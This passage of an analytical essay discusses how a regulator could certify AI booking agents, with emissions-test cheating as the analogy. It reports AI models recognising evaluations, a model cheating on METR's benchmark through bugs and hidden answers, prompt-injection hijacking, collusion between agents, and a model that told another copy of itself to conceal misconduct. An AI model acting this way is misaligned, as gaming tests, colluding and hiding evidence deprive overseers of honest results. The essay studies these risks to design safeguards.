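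The EPA announced later that month that it would screen cars for defeat devices. In November, CARB (2015) reported that it had found the same behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg by using driving schedules outside the standard test. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. It also had to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

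### Europe moves the test onto the road

European regulators had already noticed that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) notes that the European Commission set up a working group in January 2011 to design a road test. According to DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks: RDE Testing*, the EU introduced the test in 2016 for monitoring only and did not require cars to meet a NOx limit in it until September 2017.

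The laboratory limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. It later reduced the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.10, which allows 88 milligrams and leaves a margin only for errors in the portable equipment. The rules also require checks on cars already in use, for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres, and require manufacturers to publish road-test data from the approval process.

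DieselNet credits the road test with greatly increasing diesel cars' compliance under most driving conditions. But the Commission had to set conditions for a valid trip, because a tester could otherwise make almost any car pass or fail by driving it gently or harshly enough. Emissions outside those conditions do not count, so carmakers have less reason to control them. Similarly, if a regulator of booking agents publishes exactly which bookings an audit covers, operators will also know which ones it leaves out.

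### AI models that recognise evaluations

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

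Li and colleagues also summarise measurements from 2025. In one study of nine models, the best reached 83% on the same measure, and 95% on tasks in which an AI agent used tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

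The 2026 results measure whether models can spot a test when asked, but a model that can may never do so unprompted while booking an appointment. The style of the records also affects the scores. Models judged real conversations written by one version of Claude to be more natural than those written by other models, so some apparent recognition may be a reaction to style. However, other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test, so recognition seems to affect behaviour in at least some models.

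A good test can lose most of its value even if bad agents recognise it only some of the time. In the previous section's example of a tempting mock calendar, a clean run multiplied the odds that an agent is good by nine. If bad agents recognise the calendar 30% of the time and then behave, while good agents act as before, a clean run multiplies the odds by only 2.4. At 70% recognition, the factor is 1.2, and the test is almost useless.

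A certifier could use Li and colleagues' method to measure how easily agents recognise its mock calendars, then discard the most obvious ones. It could also build calendars from real booking records, or place decoys among real ones. But it would have to repeat this work for each new generation of models, and a certifier competing for clients has little reason to pay for that. Audits of real bookings avoid this problem, as long as the agent cannot tell which bookings auditors will examine.

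### When a model cheats on the test

An agent can also distort its results by cheating. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or extracted hidden information about the answers. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

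| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A certifier should therefore decide how to score cheating before it tests an agent, or operators will argue afterwards for whichever rule suits them. In a test of disposition, the certifier should fail any agent it catches cheating, because cheating is the conduct the test is meant to detect.

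Some cheating will still go undetected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. If violations disappeared from a regulator's certified tier, the regulator would also have to wonder whether agents were hiding them.

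METR thinks only deep access to a developer's internal systems could settle the matter. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training could teach a model to conceal its intentions, and METR credits OpenAI for avoiding this. A certifier could ask developers to show that they follow the same policy and to hand over records of misconduct inside the company. The certifier would need a legal right to this material. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

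### Changing the agent after certification

After an agent passes the test, its operator can change its instructions, tools or model, and so run a different agent from the one tested. Volkswagen did something similar with cars it had already sold. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, engineers suspected that the cars' low-emission test mode was damaging their exhaust systems. In 2014 they improved how well the software recognised a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel, so that cars would spend less time in that mode. They installed the change in existing cars through a software update and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

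The certifier should therefore test what an update does, as CARB did with the recall, and ignore the operator's description of it. The scheme already requires a new test after most changes, but an operator could still alter its agent gradually. Suppose an update passes a short test if it raises the violation rate by less than half a percentage point. Ten such updates could then raise the rate from 0.1% to about 5%. The certifier can prevent this by comparing each version with the one that passed the last full test instead of the version just before it.

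The fingerprint that identifies a certified configuration can also miss changes that affect an agent's behaviour. An agent may call a tool that runs on another company's server, and that company can change the tool without changing its name. An agent that remembers earlier bookings may also start to behave differently while its instructions stay the same. The certifier could require fixed tool versions and clear the agent's memory at intervals, but some useful agents depend on outside services or on remembering their users.

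Strict rules on changes may also lead an operator to put off an urgent security repair, if it loses certified status whenever it updates its model. The regulator could audit the updated agent at the ordinary rate for a few weeks while letting the operator keep the other benefits of certification.

### Stolen identities and hijacked agents

An outsider may try to exploit somebody else's certification. A thief who steals an operator's secret key can make other software look certified, and a dishonest operator could rent out its identity. Outsiders can also hijack an honest agent through prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent is then like the commuters who unknowingly carried drugs through the SENTRI lane, and testing how it tends to behave under normal instructions would not have revealed the danger.

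Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark in which attacks that combined several methods averaged an 84% success rate across ten settings. In another study he cites, twenty researchers attacked live agents for two weeks and traced the failures to the combination of memory, tools and delegated authority. Ruan's paper is unreviewed and the benchmark predates today's models, so these results show that hijacking was feasible but are weak evidence of how often it would work on a booking agent now.

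The credentials that Kroehl describes make borrowing harder. Each belongs to a named holder and can bar the holder from delegating its authority. If delegation is allowed, the second agent never receives more authority than the first had. The system can also monitor an agent at the operating-system level, where the agent's own software can't suppress the record.

None of this stops a hijacked agent that presents its own valid credential and stays within its permissions, so those permissions should be narrow. An agent that can change only its own patient's appointments cannot cancel anyone else's, even if it reads instructions on a web page to do so. The certifier should also include hostile instructions in its tests, although it can test only for attacks it has thought of.

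Hijacked agents present the regulator with the same dilemma as SENTRI members whose cars were used by others to hide drugs. The regulator should not fine an operator that promptly reports a hijacking, but it should return the agent to ordinary inspection until the operator fixes the weakness. An agent that outsiders can easily control doesn't belong in a lightly inspected group, whoever was at fault. The logs may help expose false claims of hijacking because they would show any hostile text, but they wouldn't always show who put it there.

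### Building up trust and then spending it

An operator can behave well for months to earn certified status and then give it up for one large gain. Under the extended deterrence condition, the scheme can deter a single violation only if the gain from it is at most the audit rate times the sum of the fine and the value of certified status.

With an audit rate of 5%, a fine of 50 and a status worth 150, that limit is 10. A spare slot for a routine check-up might be worth 10 to an operator, but a slot with a sought-after surgeon could be worth 100, and the expected loss from taking it would still be 10. A long record of honest check-up bookings is weak evidence that the operator would be honest about the surgeon's slot, because it has never had that much to gain from cheating.

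| Gain from one violation | Audit rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100% |
| More than 200 | No audit rate is high enough |

The regulator must therefore cap the value of what a certified agent may do under light inspection. With these numbers, the cap at a 5% audit rate is 10, or 8 if auditors recognise only 80% of violations. The agent could still book the surgeon, but auditors would examine half of such bookings. It could not make bookings worth more than 200 unless a person approved them or the penalty were larger.

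A cap on each action is not enough if the agent can act many times. Kroehl's sample credential would allow 20 transactions an hour for 12 hours a day, so the daily total could reach 240 times the limit on each transaction. The regulator should cap the total as well.

An operator that plans to shut down has no future status to lose and may leave no money to pay a fine. Suppose it gains 200 by holding 20 spare slots in its last month. As before, auditors have a 64% chance of finding at least one violation, but the operator will be gone by then. The regulator could hold a deposit until auditors have finished checking the final month, and keep it if they find a violation. A deposit of about 312 would make the expected loss equal to the gain.

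An agent may also start misbehaving under pressure without anyone planning it. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31% of agents became deceptive during crises, without any explicit reward for deception, and accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest ones. Such a simulation is weak evidence about real bookings, but it gives the certifier a reason to test agents in severe shortages and with stakes as high as the cap allows.

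The cap depends on the regulator's estimate of what a violation is worth, which may be badly wrong. An agent that can read patients' medical records could leak something far more valuable than any appointment. The safest course is to exclude that access from the certified permissions. Honest operators would then gain less from certification, so they would have less to lose if the regulator revoked it.

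### Using many cheap agents

An operator could register many agents to learn how the certifier sorts them, like the terrorist group that sends its members on test flights to see who gets searched. If a certifier passes 20% of bad configurations and judges each one independently, an operator that submits ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one certified. If the regulator allows only two attempts a year, the chance in a given year is 36%. The certifier can also draw its mock bookings at random from a large collection, so that one attempt reveals little about the next.

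Honest operators need to know why their agents failed, but the same explanation helps dishonest operators prepare for another attempt. The certifier could name the rule that the agent broke without describing the mock booking in which it did so.

Revocation is also a weaker deterrent when agents are cheap to replace. An operator that loses its certificate will apply again under another name if that costs less than the status is worth, so revocation never costs it more than the price of a replacement. If a new certified identity costs 5, the largest gain that the scheme can deter falls from 10 to 5% × (50 + 5), or 2.75.

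Registering an agent can cost almost nothing. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, more than 770,000 agents had registered, but only about 91,000 were active during a three-week study that Ruan cites. A regulator that counted such registrations would learn very little about how many separate operators there were.

The regulator should therefore register operators as well as agents. It would verify the firm and the people who control it, as customs services do with traders, so that a revocation applies to every agent they run. It should also make entry costly, to deter operators from getting around registration by setting up a new company. In the example, a replacement identity would have to cost about 150 to restore the full threat.

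A fee of 150 would impose that cost and deter replacement, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Ten months of ordinary inspection, at an extra cost of 15 a month, would have the same effect and also produce a record to judge. A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest operators. At an interest rate of 5%, a deposit of 150 costs them 7.50 a year, while an operator that breaks the rules loses all of it. A small clinic that runs its own booking service may still struggle to find the money for the deposit.

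Kroehl suggests another defence for systems that rely on many participants' judgement. A head count fails when anyone can create identities, so his proposal also requires the participants to belong to several independent groups, limits the influence of any one participant or group, and imposes a waiting period. It infers participants' independence from the pattern of who vouches for whom, because anyone can falsely claim to be independent. A regulator could use such patterns to look for hidden links between operators, but would probably still miss a patient fraudster who keeps several companies carefully apart.

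### Collusion among certified agents

Certified agents could also break the rule together in ways that look innocent in each agent's records. Suppose agents from two operators take turns holding a popular slot, each releasing it just as the other is ready to take it. Each log shows an appointment that a patient wanted and then cancelled. Only someone who compares the logs will see that the two agents kept everyone else from booking the slot for a month.

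Random audits of single agents are very unlikely to reveal this. If auditors examine 5% of agents each month, the chance that they pick both members of a pair is 0.25%, or about 3% over a year. If they instead examine every booking in a random 5% of clinics' calendars, a pair that works at one clinic has a 5% chance of discovery each month and a 46% chance over a year. The regulator should therefore spend part of its audit budget on checking whole calendars. The certifier could also test agents in groups, including groups that mix agents from different operators.

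Evidence that AI agents collude in practice is thin. Ruan argues that well-behaved agents can drift into collusion that audits of single agents miss, but his experimental evidence comes from other people's studies. OpenAI reported more direct evidence to METR. In some of the incidents it described, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Regulators who use AI models to help with audits should avoid using the same model that runs the agents under audit.

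A suspicious pattern in a calendar may not prove collusion, since agents running on the same model may have reacted independently to the same notice. The regulator could avoid having to prove an agreement by prohibiting the outcome itself. For example, it could bar any group of agents from keeping a slot occupied for weeks without a patient attending. It would then have to decide which agents count as a group, and some operators whose agents never communicated would face penalties for a pattern that none of them could see.
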